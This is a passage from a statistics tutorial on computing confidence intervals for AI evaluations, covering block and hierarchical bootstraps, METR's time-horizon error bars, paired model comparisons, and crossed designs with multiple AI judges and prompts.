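An evaluator with many independent trajectories doesn't need blocks. Resampling whole trajectories preserves all the dependence within each one, however long it lasts, and doesn't require stationarity. In the example of the stuck agent, suppose the evaluator has 100 runs, half with a success rate of 10% and half with 100%. Resampling whole runs gives a standard error of about 4.5 points. Resampling nine-step blocks cut from the same runs would give about 0.9 points, which is too small because the method treats blocks from the same run as independent.

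Blocks are useful when there is only one long series, such as the log of a continuously deployed system, and the claim is about that system's typical behavior. They don't help an evaluator who has five long runs and wants to generalize to new runs. That evaluator still has five sources, and dividing them into blocks only improves the estimate of variation within those five.

Separate rows in a dataset can come from the same trajectory. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* tests forecasts from 36 starting points, four in each of nine series. Starting points in the same series share data, so resampling all 36 as if they were independent gives intervals that are too narrow, according to the paper. It also resamples the nine series, but relies mainly on a sign-flipping test of the nine series averages. The smallest p-value this test can give is 0.004.

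Time windows from one forecast aren't independent either, so *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems* resampled trajectories. Its new training method had the lowest error in 42.4% of 21,146 windows, compared with 28.1% for the runner-up. Resampling the 13,111 trajectories that contained these windows gave a 95% interval of 41.7% to 43.1%. The naive formula gives the same interval to one decimal place, as expected with an average of only 1.6 windows per trajectory.

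However, the trajectories overlap. The study started 14,778 forecasts from a test series of about 15,000 time steps, so nearly every step must have been a starting point. Forecasts in the main comparison ran for 80 steps, so neighboring ones cover almost the same events. The test series contains only about 190 separate stretches of that length. If each stretch counted as a single observation, the interval for the win rate would be about ±7 points instead of ±0.7. The interval for the 14.3-point lead over the runner-up would be about ±12 points, which would still narrowly exclude zero. This calculation is cautious, because forecasts of the same event from different starting points can have different winners. A block bootstrap over starting times, with blocks of several hundred steps, would give better intervals.

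### Dependence that fades too slowly

Some series have long memory, meaning that their correlations fade so slowly that the sum of the correlations grows without limit as the series gets longer. The design effect then has no fixed value, and collecting more data reduces the error much more slowly than usual.

Zhai and colleagues simulated such series to compare the moving-block bootstrap, the HAC formula and a method called block sampling. All three used blocks of n^(2/3) observations, and the researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each setting. In the strongest case, the error in the hit rate shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.2), so 100 times as much data reduces it by only 60% instead of 90%. The results for that case were:

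| Observations in each period | False alarms at the 5% level (moving-block / HAC / block sampling) | Median width of the 95% interval, in points (moving-block / HAC / block sampling) | Correct width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32.1% / 27.5% / 13.9% | 12.0 / 11.9 / 23.3 | 25.7 |
| 65,536 | 37.2% / 35.6% / 7.9% | 6.1 / 6.1 / 13.9 | 16.3 |
| 1,048,576 | 44.4% / 43.8% / 5.7% | 2.9 / 2.9 / 8.1 | 9.7 |

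The moving-block and HAC intervals get worse with more data. With about a million observations, they are less than a third of the correct width, even though each block contains over 10,000 observations. The moving-block bootstrap joins independently drawn blocks, which removes all correlation beyond the block length. The HAC formula leaves out the same correlations. In the setting with the weakest memory, both methods did well in long series, with false alarm rates of 5.6% and 5.7% at the largest size. In an intermediate setting, both rates were still about 13%.

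Block sampling repeats the whole procedure on pairs of adjacent blocks from the data instead of joining blocks together. For each pair, it sets the forecast range on the first block and measures the hit rate on the second, which shows how much the hit rate varies over short periods. It then estimates the strength of the memory and uses it to scale the results to the full length. The method needs a lot of data, as the 13.9% false alarm rate with 4,096 observations shows. Zhai and colleagues proved that it works only for stationary series with normally distributed noise.

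They also applied it to a year of hourly forecasts of electricity demand in New England. About 91.2% of the outcomes fell within ranges designed to contain 90% of them. The difference from 90% was significant in a test that assumed the hours were independent, but not in one that used block sampling.

An evaluator can check for this problem by plotting the standard error against the block length. If the error levels off before the blocks become a large share of the series, the dependence probably fades quickly enough. If it keeps rising, the cause may be long memory or a change partway through the series, and a standard block interval is probably too narrow.

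## Repeated attempts, tasks and task families

Evaluations of AI agents often include several attempts at each task, and some tasks may form a family of variants, such as different bugs planted in the same program. Such data are nested, because each attempt belongs to one task and each task to one family. Attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, and so do tasks from the same family.

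Pooling all attempts as if they were independent ignores both kinds of similarity. In the example of 12 code repositories, an agent made four attempts at each of 240 tasks and succeeded in 60% of them. Pooling the 960 attempts gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/960), or 1.6 points, and a 95% interval of ±3.1 points, but the correct interval for new repositories is ±9.2 points. With 400 attempts per task, the pooled interval would shrink to ±0.3 points, while the correct one would still be ±8.9 points.

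### How much more attempts can help

Suppose an evaluation has F families with m tasks each, and the model makes k attempts at every task. Let σ_f² be the variance of the families' true success rates, σ_t² the variance of the tasks' true success rates within a family, and σ_a² the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. The variance of the average score is then

$$V=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{Fm}+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{Fmk}$$

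More attempts shrink only the attempt term. More tasks per family shrink the task and attempt terms, and more families shrink all three.

In the repository example, the variances are 0.02 for repositories, 0.10 for tasks and 0.12 for a single attempt. Averaging over four attempts reduces the last of these to 0.03. Repositories contribute 75% of the variance of the score, tasks 19% and attempts 6%. Doubling the attempts per task to eight would take 960 more runs and narrow the interval only from ±9.2 to ±9.1 points. Spreading the original 960 runs over 24 repositories, with ten tasks from each, would narrow it to ±7.3.

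For an evaluator who cares only about these 240 tasks, eight attempts per task would narrow the interval from ±2.2 to ±1.5 points.

### Resampling at every level

The hierarchical bootstrap resamples families, tasks and attempts in turn:

1. Draw F families at random with replacement.
2. Within each drawn family, draw as many tasks as the family has, with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw as many attempts as the task has, with replacement.
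4. Recompute the statistic on the resulting dataset.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

This procedure tends to make the interval too wide, even though it appears to mimic repeating the evaluation with new families, tasks and attempts. The observed families already differ partly by chance. One family may have a high average because it happens to contain easy tasks, or because the model got lucky on them. Drawing whole families reproduces this chance variation, and steps 2 and 3 then add more.

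For the average score in a balanced evaluation, the excess has a simple formula. The averages of the observed families vary around the true score with variance FV, since V is the variance of the mean of F such averages. Drawing F families in step 1 therefore gives the artificial score a variance of (1 − 1/F)V on average. That is already the correct variance, apart from the usual shortfall when there are few sources. Step 2 adds the spread of the observed task scores within families, which includes some attempt noise, and step 3 adds the spread of attempts within tasks:

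$$\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\bar s^{*})\big]=\Big(1-\frac1F\Big)V+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\frac{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_a^2/k}{Fm}+\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)\frac{\sigma_a^2}{Fmk}$$

When F, m and k are all large, this is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{F}+\frac{2\,\sigma_t^2}{Fm}+\frac{3\,\sigma_a^2}{Fmk}$$

The procedure counts task noise twice and attempt noise three times. In the worst case, families and tasks don't differ, so all the variation in the data is attempt noise and the interval is √3 (about 1.73) times as wide as it should be.

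The table below shows typical intervals for the repository example, and for a variant in which all repositories have the same success rate and the variance between tasks is 0.12 instead of 0.10:

| Method | Repositories differ | Repositories don't differ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct interval for new repositories | ±9.2 points | ±4.9 points |
| Pool all attempts | ±3.1 | ±3.1 |
| Resample repositories only | ±8.8 | ±4.7 |
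| Resample repositories and tasks | ±9.9 | ±6.7 |
| Resample repositories, tasks and attempts | ±10.1 | ±7.0 |

Resampling only the repositories gives an interval about 4% too narrow because there are just 12 of them, and the factor G/(G − 1) corrects this. Resampling at all three levels gives an interval 9% too wide if repositories differ and 42% if they don't.

The extra width is not a reliable safety margin when there are few families. With 12 repositories, the hierarchical bootstrap's interval of ±10.1 points was close to the ±10.3 from a t critical value, but only by coincidence. With 200 tasks per repository, the overcounting that widens the bootstrap interval would almost disappear, while the problem of having only 12 repositories would remain.

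It is better to resample only the highest level that a repeat of the evaluation would replace, and to keep everything below it intact. For claims about new families, this means a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole families. For claims about new tasks from the same families, the analyst resamples tasks within each family and keeps each task's attempts together. Resampling attempts makes sense only if the tasks stay fixed.

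### METR's time horizon

METR uses the hierarchical bootstrap for the error bars on one of the most widely quoted charts of AI progress. The chart shows each model's 50% time horizon, which is the time that humans typically take to complete tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

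Alexander Barry of METR explains the calculation in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The task suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with between one and 20 tasks in each, and models typically made eight attempts per task. Every task has a length t, which is either the time that skilled people needed or an estimate of it. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rates:

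$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

At t = h the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family with a single task, instead of 16 times. To get an interval, METR resamples families, tasks and attempts, then recomputes the weights and refits the curve for each resampled dataset.

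This procedure counts some noise more than once, but probably not enough to matter much. For an average score over 80 families of three tasks, where the model solves each task either always or never, the hierarchical interval would be about 29% too wide if all families had the same success rate. It would be about 7% too wide if half the variance in task scores lay between families. These figures are only a rough guide, because a time horizon isn't an average and METR's families are unequal.

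METR's intervals are far wider than such an excess could explain. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026), Thomas Kwa of METR gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the estimate is 2.7 times the lower end, and the upper end is 4.2 times the estimate. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The errors used to be a factor of about two in each direction, but they grew as models began to solve most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

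The interval is wide partly because the curve has a shallow slope. Barry's figures imply that Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. At that slope, doubling the horizon would raise the success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60%. An error of ten percentage points in the success rate on long tasks can therefore change the estimated horizon by a factor of two, and the suite has few long tasks for estimating that rate.

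The lack of long tasks also explains why the upper ends are so far from the estimates. To find an upper limit, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, but no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. METR doubted that Opus 4.5 could have a horizon of over 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the estimates, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

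METR has since extended the suite with tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's account of its latest evaluations, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure.

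### Attempts that agree

A model with a two-hour horizon could solve half of all two-hour tasks every time, or it could have an even chance on each of them. METR reports results between these two cases. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance had been even on every task, six attempts at a task would have all succeeded or all failed only 3% of the time.

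These proportions show how little a repeated attempt can add. Suppose GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on each task with mixed results and always succeeds or always fails on each of the others. The correlation between two attempts at the same task is then 0.67. Six attempts per task give as much information about the average success rate as 1.4 independent attempts per task would, and an unlimited number would give only as much as 1.5.

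Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found similar agreement throughout METR's public data, which covers 26 models and 228 tasks. They calculated that if the fitted curves were right and the attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would agree about 60% of the time, since many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given model. In the data, all the attempts agreed 83% of the time. Two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, and all attempts at a task share its difficulty.

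This finding rules out an interval based on pooled attempts, but METR's interval doesn't assume that attempts are independent, because the bootstrap redraws whole families and tasks. METR does assume independence when it fits the curve. Nguyen and Fithian call that assumption "certainly wrong", but point out that the fitted curve can still be accurate.

Attempts could also have similar results because they ran at the same time on the same computers. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested for this by comparing pairs of attempts from the same batch with pairs from different batches. In the newer of METR's two public datasets, the extra correlation within batches was −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.09. This is weak evidence that there is no extra correlation, because in simulations the test detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 only 5–13% of the time. A technical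 fault that affects a whole batch of runs across many families would also make the families dependent on each other. Neither METR's bootstrap nor Zhao's, which redraws only families, accounts for that.

### What the interval leaves out

METR's bootstrap fits the same type of curve to every artificial dataset and treats the human task lengths as exact. The interval therefore doesn't account for errors in the shape of the curve or in the task lengths.

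Barry shows how much the curve's shape can matter by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower. With few long tasks to constrain it, the shallower curve then crosses 50% at too long a task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

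Instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve shared by all models. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals.

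The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen task families better than the old curve did, by all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. But for most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. The two curves are nearly the same for the most capable models, so the correction affects the earlier part of the trend more than recent estimates.

The 80% horizon also depends on whether it is defined by average success over all tasks or by success on a task of typical difficulty. METR's curve uses the average. Mixing easy and hard tasks flattens that curve, so success falls more steeply with length for a typical task, and the 80% horizon for a typical task can be much longer. According to Zhao's summary, Jonas Moss (2026) modeled tasks of the same length as having different difficulties, and found that this changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. An interval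 for one horizon doesn't account for the difference between the two.

Errors in task lengths are harder to assess. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times likely include many overestimates, so a model that solves those tasks appears to handle longer tasks than it does.

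To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no noise. This method, called SIMEX, lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The result is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contains increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Barry concludes that the correction for leading models might be about 30%, but could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

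In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including random errors in the human times widened the intervals by a modest 14%. If these errors are independent of the other sources of uncertainty, their standard error is about 55% of the one METR already reports. Systematic errors could have a larger effect because they don't average out over many tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

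Some corrections would raise the horizons. METR uses only successful human attempts, but a person who gives up after five hours provides evidence that the task takes longer than that. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%. Kwa agrees that including failed attempts would increase the task lengths, but says people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

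Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and the bootstrap includes it. For instance, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, when Barry excluded the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total. Most of the drop came from the model's high scores on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop just reflects the influence of a few tasks.

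Barry judges that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the estimates inside the published intervals, but this is barely true when the changes are combined. Correcting for noise in the task lengths and using only private tasks gives Opus 4.6 a horizon between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve. The lower end of the published interval is about 5 hours 18 minutes, and an interval around one of these corrected estimates would extend well below that.

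The bootstrap also can't account for kinds of tasks missing from the suite. Kwa notes that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.

### Disputes over the intervals

*How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people base sweeping claims about AI timelines and competition between countries on just 14 samples. It also criticizes the fit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated horizon was 59 minutes although it succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. The 60% figure had a margin of 15 points, so the true rate might have been below 50%. The criticism of the curve is still sound, and refitting the same type of curve thousands of times doesn't address it.

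Kwa agrees that individual estimates are imprecise but defends the long-run trend. The trend is less sensitive to errors because horizons have grown so much, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That is a factor of 180, or about 7.5 doublings. An error of a factor of two in the latest estimate would add or remove one doubling, changing the average doubling time by roughly 12–15%. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

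An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which can't be checked with the public data.

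METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models when it enlarged its task suite in January, and the new values generally fell within the earlier intervals. This is reassuring about the software and the added tasks, but it is a weak test of the intervals because the two sets of estimates share many tasks. According to Zhao, 155 of the 170 tasks in the older dataset also appear in the newer one, so the estimates should agree much more closely than if the tasks were separate.

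The width of the intervals can also mislead readers who compare models. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap from 5.3 to 20.4 hours, which might suggest that METR can't tell which model is better. But both models faced many of the same tasks, so their results are correlated. Kwa replies that errors for comparisons between models are therefore "a bit smaller" than those for individual horizons. If the logarithms of two estimated horizons have the same standard error and a correlation of r, the standard error of their difference is

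$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}}=\mathrm{SE}\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

This is smaller than the error for a single model only if r is above 0.5. METR's published intervals don't provide r, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. A cluster bootstrap that draws the same families for both models and refits both curves would give an interval for the ratio of the two horizons, and the models differ significantly if it excludes 1. Even with the smaller errors, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

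## Items crossed with judges, prompts and models

Items are crossed with models when every model gets the same items. This usually makes comparisons between models, such as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, more precise. Items are often also crossed with a few judges or prompts, which adds an error that the naive interval leaves out.

### A grid of scores

Suppose two AI judges rate the same four answers from 0 to 10:

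| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Each score here shares a row with one other score and a column with three. Judge A scores answers 4 points higher than judge B on average, which raises all four rows, so the rows are not independent. They would be independent if the judges were nested in the answers, with a separate pair of judges for each answer.

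A cluster bootstrap that draws whole rows gives a standard error of 0.61 for the overall average. Every resampled dataset contains both judges equally often, so this standard error doesn't include how much the average would change with other judges. Drawing whole columns gives a standard error of 1.41, but leaves out the variation between answers.

Let each score be the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the judge and a remainder specific to that item and judge. If these effects are independent, the average over I items and J judges has variance

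$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{IJ}$$

Resampling rows estimates the first and last terms but omits the middle one. Omitting it is correct for a claim about these two judges' ratings, but not for a claim about how AI judges in general would rate the answers.

### Two models on the same items

When two models answer the same questions, the analyst can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and treat the differences as the data. If the scores have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation r, the average difference has variance

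$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

Suppose one model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and another gets 78%. The first model alone is right on 40 questions, the second alone is right on 20, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 940. The standard error of the 2-point lead is 0.77 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.82 points and an interval from −1.6 to 5.6.

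A bootstrap of the lead must likewise use the same drawn questions for both models, or it returns the wider interval.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit of pairing on 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard, covering five small models and four benchmarks. Calculations that ignored the pairing overestimated the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

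Pairing doesn't remove dependence between questions. If one model is better at law and the other at physics, the differences between their scores are correlated within each subject. Kotawala examined this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, using the top ten models on a later version of the leaderboard. Kotawala calls a lead resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a lead of that size 80% of the time in a test at the 5% level, which requires a lead of at least 2.8 standard errors.

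Four of the nine leads between neighboring ranks were unresolved when Kotawala treated the questions as independent, and six were unresolved after clustering by subject. Four of the nine pairs show why:

| Ranks | Lead (points) | Correlation between the models' scores | Questions needed if independent | Questions needed with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.92 | about 1,700 | 2,327 |
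| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 432 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 5,786 | 39,009 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | about 13,100 | 24,632 |

The first model's 1.18-point lead over the second is distinguishable from zero, but the fourth model's 6.61-point lead over the fifth is not. The top two models got nearly the same questions right, and their small differences hardly depended on the subject. The fourth model's lead came mainly from particular subjects. The intraclass correlation of the differences between the fourth and fifth models was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, the design effect was 31.5.

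An unresolved lead can still be statistically significant. Kotawala's figures imply that the 6.61-point lead is about 2.6 clustered standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level even with the t critical value for 14 subjects. The fifth model's lead over the sixth had a p-value of 0.00006 when the questions were treated as independent, but it is only about 1.6 clustered standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level.

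The count of six unresolved pairs stayed at five or six in 99.9% of bootstrap draws of the subjects, but it depends more on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in half gave five unresolved pairs, random groups gave four, and grouping questions by how many of the ten models solved them gave nine. The last result isn't evidence of shared sources, because those groups were based on the scores themselves. If the 14 subjects are fixed strata rather than a sample, four is closer to the right count.

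### The error that more items can't reduce

Because the error from the choice of judges and prompts doesn't shrink as items are added, the variance of the score approaches a floor. With J judges and V prompt wordings crossed with the items,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)\;\to\;\frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{V}$$

If some judges react differently to some wordings, the floor has a further term, divided by JV.

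Suppose scores run from 0 to 100% and judges' severity has a standard deviation of 4 points, which is a variance of 0.0016 on a 0-to-1 scale. Suppose also that the item variance is 0.12 and the remaining variance is 0.08. With two judges and 1,000 answers, the correct 95% interval is ±6.1 points. Ten times as many answers would narrow it only to ±5.6, and an unlimited number to ±5.5. Ten judges with the original 1,000 answers would narrow it to ±3.3.

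Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* tested the effect of this floor using 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Three AI judges each scored every match with five prompt wordings. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value, then drew samples of matches and computed naive intervals from a single judge and wording. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000.

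The larger sample did worse because adding matches shrinks the naive standard error but not the error from choosing one judge and wording. In a rough calculation that assumes approximately normal errors, coverage of 78% means that the error from this choice was about 1.25 times the naive standard error. With 100 matches, the naive standard error is about 4.5 times larger, so the same error barely matters and coverage should be about 94%. With 10,000 matches, coverage would fall to about 49%.

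Messing also computed intervals that included the estimated variation between judges and between wordings. These covered the true value at least 95% of the time but were too wide, because they allowed for new judges and wordings, while the true value was an average over the 15 combinations in the study. When that average is the target, the analyst should take the mean of each match's 15 scores and resample only the matches.

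The main source of error varies between evaluations. On 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences in judges' overall severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the score, while the overall effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, would reduce the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, which needs no judge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the wordings for only 2.7%.

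That last figure excludes a fifth wording, which had no instruction to answer with a letter and led to many cut-off responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. An evaluator therefore has to decide which prompts count as versions of the same question before estimating how much prompts matter.

Comparing two models under the same judge removes the judge's general severity, which shifts both scores equally, but not the judge's preference for one of the models. The same applies to the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, Messing estimated that the match between model and harness shifts scores with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the shifts for two models are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores under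 one harness is at least 3.5 × √2, or 4.9 points, however many tasks the benchmark has.

The leaderboard's intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 neighboring pairs of models. Once Messing included variation between harnesses, all 16 pairs of intervals overlapped. Overlap is a crude test of a difference, but a floor of 4.9 points would make most small leads inconclusive. A buyer who will use exactly the leaderboard's harness can leave out the variation between harnesses.

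### Two-way clustered errors

To include both items and judges, an analyst can use the two-way clustered standard error that Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011) described in *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering*. It allows any two scores to be correlated if they share an item or a judge:

1. Compute the clustered variance with items as the clusters.
2. Compute it again with judges as the clusters.
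3. Add the two, and subtract the variance computed with each combination of item and judge as its own cluster.

The subtraction is necessary because steps 1 and 2 both include every score's own squared residual. For an average of n scores, with e_ij as the residual of item i under judge j,

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\sum_j e_{ij}\Big)^2+\sum_j\Big(\sum_i e_{ij}\Big)^2-\sum_{i,j}e_{ij}^2}$$

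In the grid of four answers, the three sums are 24, 128 and 48, so the standard error is √104/8, or 1.27. Multiplying each sum by the usual factor of G/(G − 1) raises the standard error to 1.91.

The formula can also give an impossible result. If the judges had given the four answers 7 and 5, 5 and 7, 7 and 5, and 5 and 7, the first two sums would be zero and the estimated variance would be negative. The working paper *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008) reports that negative variances are infrequent and occur mainly when there are very few clusters and no real need to cluster in both directions. It suggests using the larger of the two one-way standard errors instead, but in this example both are zero.

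The working paper tested the method on earnings data for 1.36 million American women, using invented laws that varied by state and year. Without clustering, a test at the 5% level found an effect 93% of the time. That rate was still above 17% with clustering only by state or only by year, and fell to 8.9% with two-way clustering.

The theory requires many clusters of both kinds, so the smaller of the two counts is the limiting one. Cameron and colleagues therefore suggest using a t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the smaller count minus one. Even with this adjustment, tests rejected a true hypothesis up to 12.6% of the time in simulations with a ten-by-ten grid of clusters. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) proposes a permutation test for regressions that avoids the variance formula and remains valid in small samples. The test assumes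 that shuffling the rows or columns of errors leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

### The pigeonhole bootstrap

The pigeonhole bootstrap extends the cluster bootstrap to crossed data, and like it can handle statistics other than averages. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyzed how it behaves when the grid has gaps and some rows or columns are much fuller than others. The procedure is:

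1. Draw I items at random with replacement.
2. Separately, draw J judges at random with replacement.
3. Keep the score for every combination of a drawn item and a drawn judge. If an item appears twice and a judge three times, their score appears six times.
4. Recompute the statistic.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several thousand times.

*Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000) proves that no resampling scheme that draws rows, columns or cells by a rule independent of the scores can estimate the variance of a crossed average consistently in all cases. Nor can such a scheme always match the unbiased estimate, which requires a subtraction and can be negative, because the variance of a set of resampled averages is never negative.

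For a complete grid, McCullagh calculated what the pigeonhole bootstrap estimates on average:

$$\Big(1-\frac1I\Big)\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{I}+\Big(1-\frac1J\Big)\frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{J}+\Big(3-\frac2I-\frac2J+\frac1{IJ}\Big)\frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{IJ}$$

With many items and many judges, the first two terms are nearly correct and the third is about three times too large, like attempt noise in the hierarchical bootstrap. The third term is small because it is divided by IJ, so the excess seldom matters unless the item and judge effects are close to zero.

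Owen applied the method to 100 million Netflix ratings of 17,770 movies by 480,189 customers. An ordinary bootstrap would have understated the movies' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 56,200. Average ratings were 0.02 points higher on Sundays than on Tuesdays. This difference was about eight times its pigeonhole standard error, large enough to distinguish from variation among movies and customers.

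*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) later proved that the method gives valid intervals for averages and many other statistics as the number of clusters grows along every crossed factor. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to any number of crossed factors. Each item, judge and prompt gets its own random weight, and each score is weighted by the product of the weights for its item, judge and prompt. The resulting intervals are usually slightly too wide.

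### Two judges and a thousand answers

AI evaluations tend to have thousands of items but only two or three judges. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers and two judges, if all the effects are normally distributed, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Typical 95% interval | Coverage for claims about judges in general |
|---|---|---|
| Correct interval, with known variances | ±6.1 points | 95% |
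| Treat all 2,000 scores as independent | ±2.0 | 47% |
| Resample answers only | ±2.5 | 58% |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | ±4.8 | 79% |
| Two-way clustering, ±1.96 standard errors | ±5.9 | 76% |
| Two-way clustering, t critical value | ±38 | almost 100% |

With two judges, the pigeonhole bootstrap draws the same judge twice in half of its artificial datasets. It captures only half of the judge variance on average, because the factor 1 − 1/J is one half. Two-way clustering with the small-sample factors gets the variance almost right on average, but its coverage is no better because it estimates the judge variance from a single difference between the two judges. If they happen to be equally strict, the interval is far too short, even though both may be more lenient than most judges.

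The t critical value protects against this but makes the interval too wide to be useful. An evaluator with only two judges can limit the claim to those judges' ratings and report ±2.5 points. For a broader claim, the evaluator needs more judges, or an estimate of judge variance from an earlier study with a larger panel of similar judges.

### Judge bias

All of these intervals are centered on the average verdict of some set of judges. If AI judges as a group favor long answers, that average is wrong. Resampling their scores can't show by how much, because the judges share this bias and judge variance measures only how they differ from one another.

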